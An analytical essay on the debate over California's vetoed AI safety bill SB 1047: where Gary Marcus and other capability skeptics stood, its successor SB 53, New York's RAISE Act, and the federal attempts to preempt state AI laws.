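Marcus wrote in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the August amendments to SB 1047 "broke my heart". He quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary of what the bill had lost: the new agency, the perjury clause, the "reasonable assurance" standard, and lawsuits over negligent practices before a catastrophe occurs. In his view, the state could now use the bill only "after something really bad happens". He expected rich companies to "make mincemeat" of the reasonable care standard, and thought some might take the risk and leave their lawyers to deal with the consequences.

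Marcus was right that the amendments had weakened enforcement, but he overstated how much. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, or a penalty for a violation that created an imminent risk. A violation that injured one person or damaged property was also enough for a penalty, even if the harm was not catastrophic. Marcus also left out the earlier start of annual audits.

Marcus still wanted the bill signed, and he hoped mainly that it would act as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, had told him that AI developers, like everyone else, already had a duty to take reasonable care under tort law, which lets people sue for damage caused by others' carelessness. The bill mostly clarified that duty, but Ramakrishnan saw considerable value in this because a law can't deter people who don't know about it. Marcus thought the bill would make companies aware that the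 quality of their safety protocols and internal investigations could matter in court. That might prevent another Ford Pinto, the 1970s car notorious for fuel tanks that could catch fire in rear-end collisions.

Companies spending $100 million on a model almost certainly had lawyers who knew about negligence, so the argument works better as a point about evidence. Under the bill's final text, developers would have had to keep their protocols and test results for as long as a model was available and five years afterwards. If a company found a danger and released the model anyway, there would be a record. The text also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The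 comparison with other developers could help a careless company if its rivals were equally careless, though none of the four considerations was conclusive.

Marcus also valued the whistleblower protections, which he said former OpenAI employees had shown to be critical. In June, current and former OpenAI employees had published an open letter saying that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. These protections also make up for some of the lost enforcement, because the Attorney General can hardly seek an injunction against a danger that only a company's staff know about.

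Marcus's remaining reasons were political. He thought passing the bill would set a useful precedent. Opponents had predicted that it would stifle innovation and drive companies out of California, but he expected that once it was law, everyone would see that "life goes on" and AI regulation would come to seem normal. He considered avoiding defeat even more important. If the bill failed, he thought, people would conclude that "Big Tech always wins", nobody would bother to try again, and later state and federal efforts would suffer.

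That fear did not come true in California after the veto. Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced another bill on the subject the next year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Marcus's more hopeful prediction was never tested because SB 1047 did not become law.

### The harms the bill left out

Marcus also complained that the bill was too narrow. He quoted a letter from Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, who opposed the bill because it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Marcus found parts of her letter problematic but shared this concern. He also listed defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to intellectual property among the neglected risks. He wanted a comprehensive federal law, partly to avoid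 a patchwork of state rules.

Wiener replied to Lofgren that SB 1047 was one bill among many, and that he had supported others on problems such as deepfakes. That answers the charge that he did not care about present harms. Marcus worried that legislators might pass SB 1047, decide that "AI has been taken care of", and forget the rest. Stix and Maas had warned that settling early on one measure carried the same risk. Marcus accepted the risk because he thought the bill's defeat would discourage further laws more than its passage would.

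### Which of his reasons depend on a forecast

Much of Marcus's case would hold even if LLMs never improved again. Companies should pay for damage their carelessness causes and should have to keep their promises to test their products, and their employees should be able to report dangers. None of this requires a view on general intelligence. His political reasons involve predictions about companies and legislators.

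As a deterrent, a law against critical harm is useful only if a covered model has some chance of causing or materially enabling such harm. Marcus thought there was such a chance, largely because malicious people could use these models. That is still a forecast, but a skeptic can accept it without believing that a machine will ever outwit humanity.

The $100 million threshold depends on the assumption that the most expensive models are the ones that need watching. This makes sense to catastrophic-risk advocates, who think that danger grows with capability and that capability grows with computing power. It fits less well with Marcus's view that what a system can access matters more than how intelligent it is. A cheap, erratic model with control of a power grid would have been exempt from every duty in the bill except the whistleblower rules. Marcus instead defended the threshold as a way to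 keep the burden on companies that could afford it.

A reader who commented on Marcus's August post shared his doubts about LLMs but drew the opposite conclusion about the bill. The reader wrote that today's models did not present the dangers the bill anticipated, and that the state would be officially endorsing the hype about them. Gebru and her co-authors made a similar complaint about the pause letter, but it applies less well to SB 1047. The bill's findings said only that future AI "may" have the potential to create novel threats if people did not properly control it, and a developer whose tests found no danger could record that result and release its model.

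Bengio and colleagues relied more heavily on a forecast that the risks would grow as AI systems overtook people in more fields. They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades". In *Yoshua Bengio*, a separate reply to Li in Fortune, Bengio (2024) called the bill a "measured first step" towards developing frontier systems safely. The professors' letter also addressed doubters, arguing that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being responsible for them. But a company has to pay for protocols and audits whether or not the danger is real, so a skeptic can reasonably ask how likely a disaster must be before the expense is worthwhile.

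### A break-even calculation

Suppose that complying with the bill costs a developer $2 million a year, and that it cuts the chance of the developer's model causing a $500 million harm by a tenth. These numbers are invented. If the chance was 4% a year to begin with, it falls to 3.6%. The difference of 0.4 percentage points, multiplied by $500 million, is $2 million, so the precautions exactly pay for themselves. In general they pay when

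yearly chance of the harm > yearly cost ÷ (share of the chance removed × size of the harm)

With a $10 billion harm, the right-hand side is $2 million ÷ (0.1 × $10 billion), or 0.2%. Somebody who put the yearly chance at 1% would reject the precautions if the worst plausible harm were $500 million, because the precautions would save an average of only $500,000 a year. If the harm were $10 billion, they would save an average of $10 million a year, five times their cost.

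For a single developer, a yearly chance of 4% amounts to about one in three over ten years, an alarming forecast that many skeptics would not share. A yearly chance of 0.2% amounts to about 2% over ten years, which someone with a low opinion of LLMs could accept more easily. On these numbers, the case for the bill depends mainly on harms far above its $500 million threshold. Some of the lesser catastrophes that Marcus fears, such as engineered pathogens, could cause that much harm. Even if compliance cost $2 million, that would be only 2% of the cost of a $100 million training run. But Marcus's point that such companies could afford the paperwork does not show that its benefits would justify the cost.

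The share of the risk that the precautions remove matters just as much, and Marcus's complaint about the amendments bears on it. If weaker enforcement meant that the precautions removed a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even points would double, to 8% and 0.4%. Only the reduction caused by the bill should count. If companies were already taking the same precautions because of tort law or their own promises, the bill would prevent less harm, though it would also cost them less.

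The calculation leaves out many of the bill's benefits and drawbacks. It puts no value on lives, although mass casualties alone were enough for a critical harm under the bill. It also ignores smaller accidents that the same precautions might prevent, and anything regulators might learn from audits and incident reports. Among the drawbacks, it omits state spending on supervision and what the public would lose if developers delayed useful products or stopped publishing open models, which was Li's main concern. It also doesn't show that the developer pays for compliance while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A $10 billion harm might be more than the developer could repay. A company considering only its own finances could therefore decline precautions that are worth far more to everyone else than they cost, which was the substance of Marcus's reply to Ng.

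## Other skeptics and critics on SB 1047, for and against

Yann LeCun has as low an opinion of LLMs as Marcus does, but he campaigned against SB 1047, which Marcus defended. Other people's positions on the bill were just as hard to predict from their view of the technology. Some supporters dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though its chief executive had said that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us".

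### LeCun and Ng on open models and applications

LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which publishes many of its models for others to download. In a post on 12 July 2024, reproduced by Fortune (2024), he wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" and slow or stop innovation. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes his argument that start-ups and academics depend on open models, so without them start-ups would "just die" and university research on large models would end, though Meta would be fine.

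In September, after more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, LeCun told them they had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, "wild overestimates of their employer's lead" and naïveté about how hard the next steps would be, VentureBeat reported.

LeCun's low expectations explain why he saw little for the bill to prevent, but not his alarm about open models. If the next steps in AI were as hard as he thought, developers would have found little danger in testing, and most could have gone on releasing models as before. His alarm makes sense only if the legal risk would have stayed high even for a fairly harmless model. He had some grounds for thinking so, because the developer of an open model can't withdraw it or monitor its use, and nobody knew what a court would regard as reasonable care.

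Andrew Ng's main objection would apply to a powerful model as much as to a weak one. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), published the day after the Assembly passed the bill, he accused legislators of regulating a general-purpose technology when they should regulate its applications. His example was the electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, even for blenders. He wanted lawmakers to assess applications such as the blender, and to ban some, such as certain munitions, outright. He praised recent federal action against deepfake pornography and fake product reviews as regulation of this kind.

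The distinction works well for honest manufacturers but badly for most of the harms in SB 1047, because the person applying the technology might be a terrorist. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author sided with the bill's supporters, asks whether al-Qaeda would comply with California's rules on applications. The motor is also a generous comparison, because bomb makers can get one anywhere, whereas the bill did not count harm from easily found information.

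Ng also argued on technical grounds that no developer could guarantee a model's safety. Anyone can fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards, and even closed models are vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. But the bill did not require a guarantee, and the ease of removing safeguards is also a reason to test an open model thoroughly before releasing it, because the developer cannot recall it afterward.

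### Critics who wanted better evidence

Academics in California had a different objection, that nobody could yet measure the risk. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, as did junior researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, quotes their objection to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". They also feared that developers would release fewer open models for them to study, and thought the bill's exemptions for such models were inadequate.

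According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, lawmakers could justify acting before any harm occurs only if they knew roughly what larger models would do, with something like the rigour of climate science. They would also have to believe that developers were hiding abilities or flaws that could cause enormous damage.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill based liability on guidance and standardized tests that did not yet exist, in a letter of 7 August published by the committee's Democrats. After the August amendments, she and Anna Eshoo, a fellow California Democrat, wrote that the bill still put speculative misuse ahead of demonstrable misuse, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). To prevent attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them.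 They added that a model published in another state would reach California over the internet anyway. This overlooks that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

The lack of good tests was a serious problem for the rule against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, because developers can hardly obey such a rule, or courts enforce it, if nobody knows how to measure the danger. The lack of tests is a much weaker objection to making companies test their models and publish their methods, which is one way to improve the science. Lofgren and Eshoo seem to have agreed, since they welcomed the new public reporting requirements and supported the whistleblower protections and the CalCompute cluster.

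Industry groups took the demand for evidence further. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) dismissed the harms as "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to cause mass casualties. By that standard, the state could act only after a mass-casualty event. A skeptic can reasonably ask for evidence short of that, such as a test showing that a model gives real help to someone planning a poisoning.

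### Skeptics whom opponents cited

Opponents of the bill also cited several skeptics who had not been discussing it. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that testimony by Emily Bender "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". Bender had testified in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo also claimed that a statistical analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in LLMs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued more narrowly that apparently sudden jumps in ability can be a product of how researchers score their tests. That leaves room for steady improvement, which would, if anything, be easier to forecast.

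Ng cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, for the idea that safety is a property of applications and not of models. Neither appears to have taken a public position on SB 1047. In the summer of 2024 they published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in Normal Tech. They urged governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they did not mention the California bill. SB 1047 combined a restriction, its bar on releasing dangerous models, with whistleblower protections that would have been useful at any level of risk, so their general view doesn't reveal which side they would have taken.

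### The charge that the law would certify hype

The best skeptical objection to SB 1047 is probably that it promotes hype about AI. Gebru and her co-authors made this charge against the pause letter, and one of Marcus's readers made it against the bill. Hype in a statute would carry more authority than hype in a petition.

AI companies profit when people believe that their products are immensely powerful, or soon will be. A warning that a model might help someone kill thousands of people also promotes the model. Customers and investors can discount the claim of such power while it comes only from the company. But if a legislature writes special rules for such models, and uses the size of the training run to decide which ones are dangerous, the state seems to have examined the claim and accepted it. Yearly audits could make this worse. If the models never had the dangerous abilities, auditors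 would collect fees for confirming this, and companies could advertise that they had passed. The public would put more trust in chatbots that still make elementary mistakes, and legislators might neglect the harm those mistakes cause.

Supporters can reply that, after the August amendments, penalties for safety violations depended on harm or an imminent risk of it. A court can establish that a model caused damage without predicting the future of AI. If LLMs were as weak as skeptics believed, the disasters would not happen and nobody would have to pay for them. The state would not have vouched for any model either. Bengio and colleagues emphasized that the bill did not require companies to get a license or an agency's permission.

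This reply largely answers the objection to the penalties. It is a weaker answer on the protocols, tests and audits, which the bill would have required even if nothing ever went wrong. The list of critical harms would also have shown what legislators thought these models might do, and a customer who heard that California was worried about chatbots and nerve gas would be unlikely to look up the penalty clause.

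The reply also has a drawback, because much of its strength comes from the cuts in enforcement that deeply disappointed Marcus. A law that applied only after harm occurred wouldn't require lawmakers to endorse any forecast, but it would be much less useful to catastrophic-risk advocates, since a fine can't undo a mass-casualty attack.

The objection that the bill was free advertising for AI companies is weakened by the fact that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. They must at least have expected the bill to hurt them more than any gain in prestige would help. Audits could also have reduced hype, since a skeptic should expect published audits of weak models to give unimpressive results. That benefit depends on having tests good enough to show what a model can't do, so the academics' complaint applies here too.

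### Who joined the supporters

The three sponsors wanted different things from the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters, the Center for AI Safety probably supplied technical expertise. Teenagers had founded Encode Justice to give young people a voice on AI. Economic Security California Action belonged to a progressive network that wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared and had proposed CalCompute. Somebody apparently made a deal to combine the network's wishes with those of the safety advocates.

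That deal was more a trade than an incompletely theorized agreement, since each partner got its own provision and accepted the other's. But the sponsors also shared some concerns. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, told Lovely that the bill raised the question "Who decides?" She said the people setting safety standards for AI could "fit in a minivan". Olle, Wiener and Encode Justice founder Sneha Revanur all said they were far more focused on catastrophes than on human extinction.

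SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, supported the bill for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten's author thought the union's letter to Newsom was mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, although people in show business showed more interest in existential risk in a later open letter. Encode Justice recruited more than 100 of the union's members. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by the blog, said some of them dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe but supported the bill out of a general dislike of AI.

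The bill had supporters in Hollywood, but Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed for Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought it had "essentially nothing to do with things they care about". He suspected Hollywood was frustrated with generative AI and wanted to regulate it in any way possible. He was right that nothing in the bill protected an actor's voice. But actors could still want AI companies to be held accountable, and a union with little power over those companies had reason to help the people confronting them. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the National Organization for Women also backed the bill, though neither focuses mainly on technology.

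The employees who provoked LeCun believed firmly in AI's power. About 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed their statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including easier access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Their support is telling because OpenAI, Google and Meta were all fighting the bill, but it is weak evidence about the dangers, since people who join AI companies tend to expect AI to be powerful.

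Elon Musk and his company xAI also supported the bill. After the August amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

### The votes and the veto

The state Senate passed an early version almost unopposed in May. Astral Codex Ten gives the final votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported the Assembly vote of 28 August as 41 to 9, perhaps because members there can add their votes after the roll call. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. By the blog's figures, the bill had enough support in the Senate but was five votes short in the Assembly.

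Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a model. It did not ask whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.
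- It was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons other than doubt about AI's capabilities. He wrote that they were growing "at an impressive pace" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

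Newsom's first two reasons seem to conflict, because one faults the bill for covering too few models and the other for covering too many uses. Wiener objected that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to the Office of Senator Wiener. The two objections are compatible if Newsom, like Ng, wanted a law based on use instead of size. But such a law would have the same weakness against terrorists as Ng's proposal.

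The argument about small models follows quite naturally from Marcus's view that access matters more than intelligence, so Astral Codex Ten's author went too far in doubting that anyone in the world believed it. One of the bill's skeptical critics had also pointed out that a dangerous future model might cost less than $100 million. But the industry had spent months demanding protection for small developers, so a bill covering their models would have met even more resistance.

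Supporters suspected that money had mattered more than any of this. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* singled out Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Newsom also heard opposition from prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Donor pressure is a plausible explanation for his decision, but none of this establishes why he made it. He vetoed the bill even though Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

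The opponents who had asked for better evidence welcomed Newsom's veto. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Ng (2024), in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, approvingly quoted Newsom's remark about empirical analysis and called for laws based on science instead of "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence".

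### What divided the skeptics

| Person or group | Doubted near-term capability? | Position on SB 1047 | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Yes | For | Companies don't keep voluntary promises |
| Some SAG-AFTRA members | Dismissed catastrophe | For | General dislike of AI, according to Ball |
| Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | No | For | Catastrophic risks might emerge within years |
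| AI company employees who signed the statement | No | For | Companies can test for severe harms |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | Against | Damage to open models |
| Andrew Ng | Partly: dismissed dangerous superintelligence | Against | Lawmakers should regulate applications |
| California academics | Doubted that anyone could assess it scientifically | Against | Damage to open models and research |
| Zoe Lofgren | Partly: doubted emergent capabilities | Against | Too little evidence, and neglect of present harms |
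| OpenAI | No | Against | The federal government should regulate severe risks |
| Gavin Newsom | No | Vetoed it | Size is a poor guide to danger |

Each side had both doubters and believers, so something else must have divided them. Financial interest explains much of the industry's opposition, and several critics had ties to the industry. LeCun worked for Meta, Ng ran an AI investment fund, and Lovely reports that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. But financial interest doesn't explain why some employees defied their own companies' position, or why two AI companies supported the bill. Interest is also hard to separate from conviction. LeCun's defence of open models suited Meta, but academics who held no shares in Meta made much the same argument.

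Ng most clearly objected to regulating technology itself, and LeCun endorsed his argument. Marcus compared AI to explosives, whose makers the law does regulate. This difference is real, but it nearly restates their positions on the bill. It also doesn't explain the position of OpenAI, which told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter for federal regulation.

The skeptics differed more clearly in their concern about open models. LeCun, Ng, the academics and Lofgren thought the bill would discourage developers from releasing such models. Marcus believed the bill's shutdown rule did not apply to open models and said little about its other possible effects on them. Bengio and Hinton feared that open models could be misused, so they had less reason to object if developers withheld some.

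Several opponents of the bill shared Marcus's distrust of large companies, so that distrust alone doesn't explain his support. Ng accused some makers of closed models of lobbying for rules that would cripple their open competitors. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulators to protect their own power. These critics expected regulation to entrench the big companies, while Marcus expected it to restrain them. They disagreed about how regulation works in practice, which can't be settled by forecasting what LLMs will be able to do.

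## State transparency laws and the fight over federal preemption

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to help decide how California should handle frontier models instead. A year later he signed a narrower law that followed much of her group's advice, and New York passed its own within three months. By then Republicans in Washington were trying to override state AI laws altogether. Gary Marcus appears to have taken no public position on either of the new laws, but he fought hard against the federal attempt to override state laws.

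### The expert report and SB 53

Li led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. According to the Office of Senator Wiener, Newsom wanted an "empirical, science-based" analysis of where frontier models were heading. The group's final report, published in June 2025, neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. It favoured rules that produce information: disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. This was a sensible answer to the academics who had complained that nobody could measure the risk, because such rules are useful whether the evidence proves alarming or not.

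Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 earlier that year with only two provisions, whistleblower protections and the CalCompute public computing cluster. Even Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had liked both provisions in SB 1047, and the state Senate passed the early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. In July, Wiener added duties for developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to do so. The Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

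The heaviest duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new frontier model. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law counts an event as a catastrophe if it seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

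Legislators weakened the bill shortly before passing it. A California Legislature analysis lists the late changes:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused harm.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, though they still had to send the state confidential summaries.

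The same changes barred California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, much as Congress would try to bar states from doing so.

The bill's sponsors were nearly the same as in 2024. A second California Legislature analysis lists them as Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from AI. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while business groups such as CalChamber opposed it.

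### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. One of its two sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, thought AI companies had not kept the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023, and like Marcus, he wanted a law that would make them do so. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that labour groups, start-ups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton supported him.

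Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The June version had banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have. The amended version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

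New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts.

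| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of who is covered | Computing and cost of training | Computing and company revenue | Computing and company revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
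| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Some employees | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A capability skeptic has less to object to in the two new laws than in SB 1047. They still single out frontier models as possible causes of catastrophe, but no company has to prove that its model can't cause one or pay an auditor to confirm that the model is too weak to do so. The revenue test also fits Marcus's argument for SB 1047's threshold, that rich companies could afford the paperwork. Catastrophic-risk advocates gave up more, because a developer that honestly published an inadequate plan, followed it and released a dangerous model might not break either law.

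LawAI, an AI law research organisation, had answered legal scholars' criticisms of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act by arguing that if such laws failed, worse ones or none would follow. Someone who fears a catastrophe would see the outcome in California as confirming this. Opponents of SB 1047 could reasonably reply that SB 53 was the better law they had been asking for.

### The moratorium on state laws

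In May 2025, while both bills were still in progress, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Constitution lets Congress override state law, and Congress often does so when it sets a national standard, but this time it proposed none. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought much of the debate was confused because people did not distinguish replacing state laws from suspending them.

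Marcus and the Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester attacked the provision in an open letter, which seven other state legislators co-signed. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), the version Lawfare published on 19 May, listed harms that states would be unable to address, including discriminatory lending, unsafe autonomous vehicles and workplace surveillance. Twenty states already had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Hester and Marcus also objected that the moratorium would block laws holding AI companies liable for catastrophic damage, such as the one California had tried to pass. The same provision threatened both the laws that AI ethics critics wanted and those that catastrophic-risk advocates wanted, so Hester and Marcus did not have to rank them.

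Hester and Marcus exaggerated when they wrote in the letter that states could not regulate AI "in any way", since a state could still have applied its general laws on fraud or negligence to AI. They also suggested that the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. That argument is risky for someone who wants a comprehensive federal law, because if AI regulation belonged to the states, Congress could not easily set national rules either. Their better argument was that Congress had done almost nothing and was stopping the only governments that had acted.

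Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposed the moratorium, but his reason rested on a forecast that Marcus would not accept. Amodei thought AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, so he considered ten years without state action much too long. He wrote that a moratorium with no federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", according to Quartz. Tech Policy Press' *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Shortsighted and Ill-Conceived* reported that a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed it too.

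At the end of June, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn offered a compromise that might have divided these opponents. It cut the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for laws protecting children, artists and workers, but not for laws on catastrophic risk. An organisation concerned only with present harms could have accepted it. The consumer group Public Citizen rejected it in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), saying the new language "fixes nothing". Blackburn then abandoned the deal and led the effort to remove the moratorium.

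On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed it, because Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear he had lost. But the opposition was broad. Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argued that Democrats and Republicans both had strong reasons to let states protect consumers from large technology companies. When Wiener expanded SB 53 that month, Encode published a statement in which Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action cited the moratorium's defeat as a reason for California to act.

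### Marcus on federal law and the patchwork

Less than a year before that letter, in August 2024, Marcus wanted a federal law partly because "a messy state-by-state patchwork" could stifle AI development (Marcus). Supporters of preemption, whom he opposed in the letter, made much the same complaint. The December 2025 executive order warned that differing state laws would burden companies and slow innovation, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

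The two positions are consistent if Marcus ranks the possibilities in this order:

1. good federal rules
2. a patchwork of state rules
3. no rules

Replacing the patchwork of state laws with good federal rules would be an improvement, but the moratorium would have made things worse by blocking state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Marcus made nearly the same argument in *Mayday* in November 2025, writing that replacing state standards with federal ones makes sense only if sensible federal standards exist, and that Congress had not put anything serious to a vote.

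Supporters of a moratorium might reply that it would give Congress time to write those standards. Suppose somebody values good federal rules at 100 points, the state laws at 40, and no rules at zero, and that Congress has a 20% chance of passing good rules within a few years if the state laws stay. Keeping the state laws is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40, or 52 points. Suspending them first is worth 100 times the chance that Congress then passes good rules, so the moratorium would have to raise that chance from 20% to more than 52%. These numbers are invented, but the weak point in the supporters' case is the assumption that a moratorium would raise the chance at all. AI companies want federal law largely because it would spare them from following many different state laws. If Congress suspended the state laws first, the companies would have little reason to help pass anything else.

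Someone who valued the state laws at only 10 points would need the chance to rise to just 28%. Marcus's remark about the patchwork is a reason to value state laws less. But he made it in an essay urging California to pass one, so he clearly thought they were better than nothing. His 2025 writings on preemption hardly mention the drawbacks of a patchwork. He also hasn't explained how good a federal law would have to be for him to give up the state ones, which was the subject of most of the disputes in 2026.

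### The executive order

Republicans tried again after the Senate vote. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes how House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025. That attempt also failed. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

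Marcus, a capability skeptic, responded the same day in *A sad day for America*. He observed that the order's opponents ranged from the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar to Ron DeSantis, Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley on the right. He predicted that Trump would get the blame for anything that went wrong, from teenage suicides to bioweapons attacks that AI had made easier. He also quoted Adam Billen of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. Billen thought the White House was using an order because it could not get what it wanted from Congress.

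But he overstated the order's immediate effect when he wrote that it left the country with "essentially" no AI regulation. An order to sue states does not repeal their laws. Four days later, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, described the legal position more accurately. He argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that the president could not block state AI regulation by executive order alone. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that week, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

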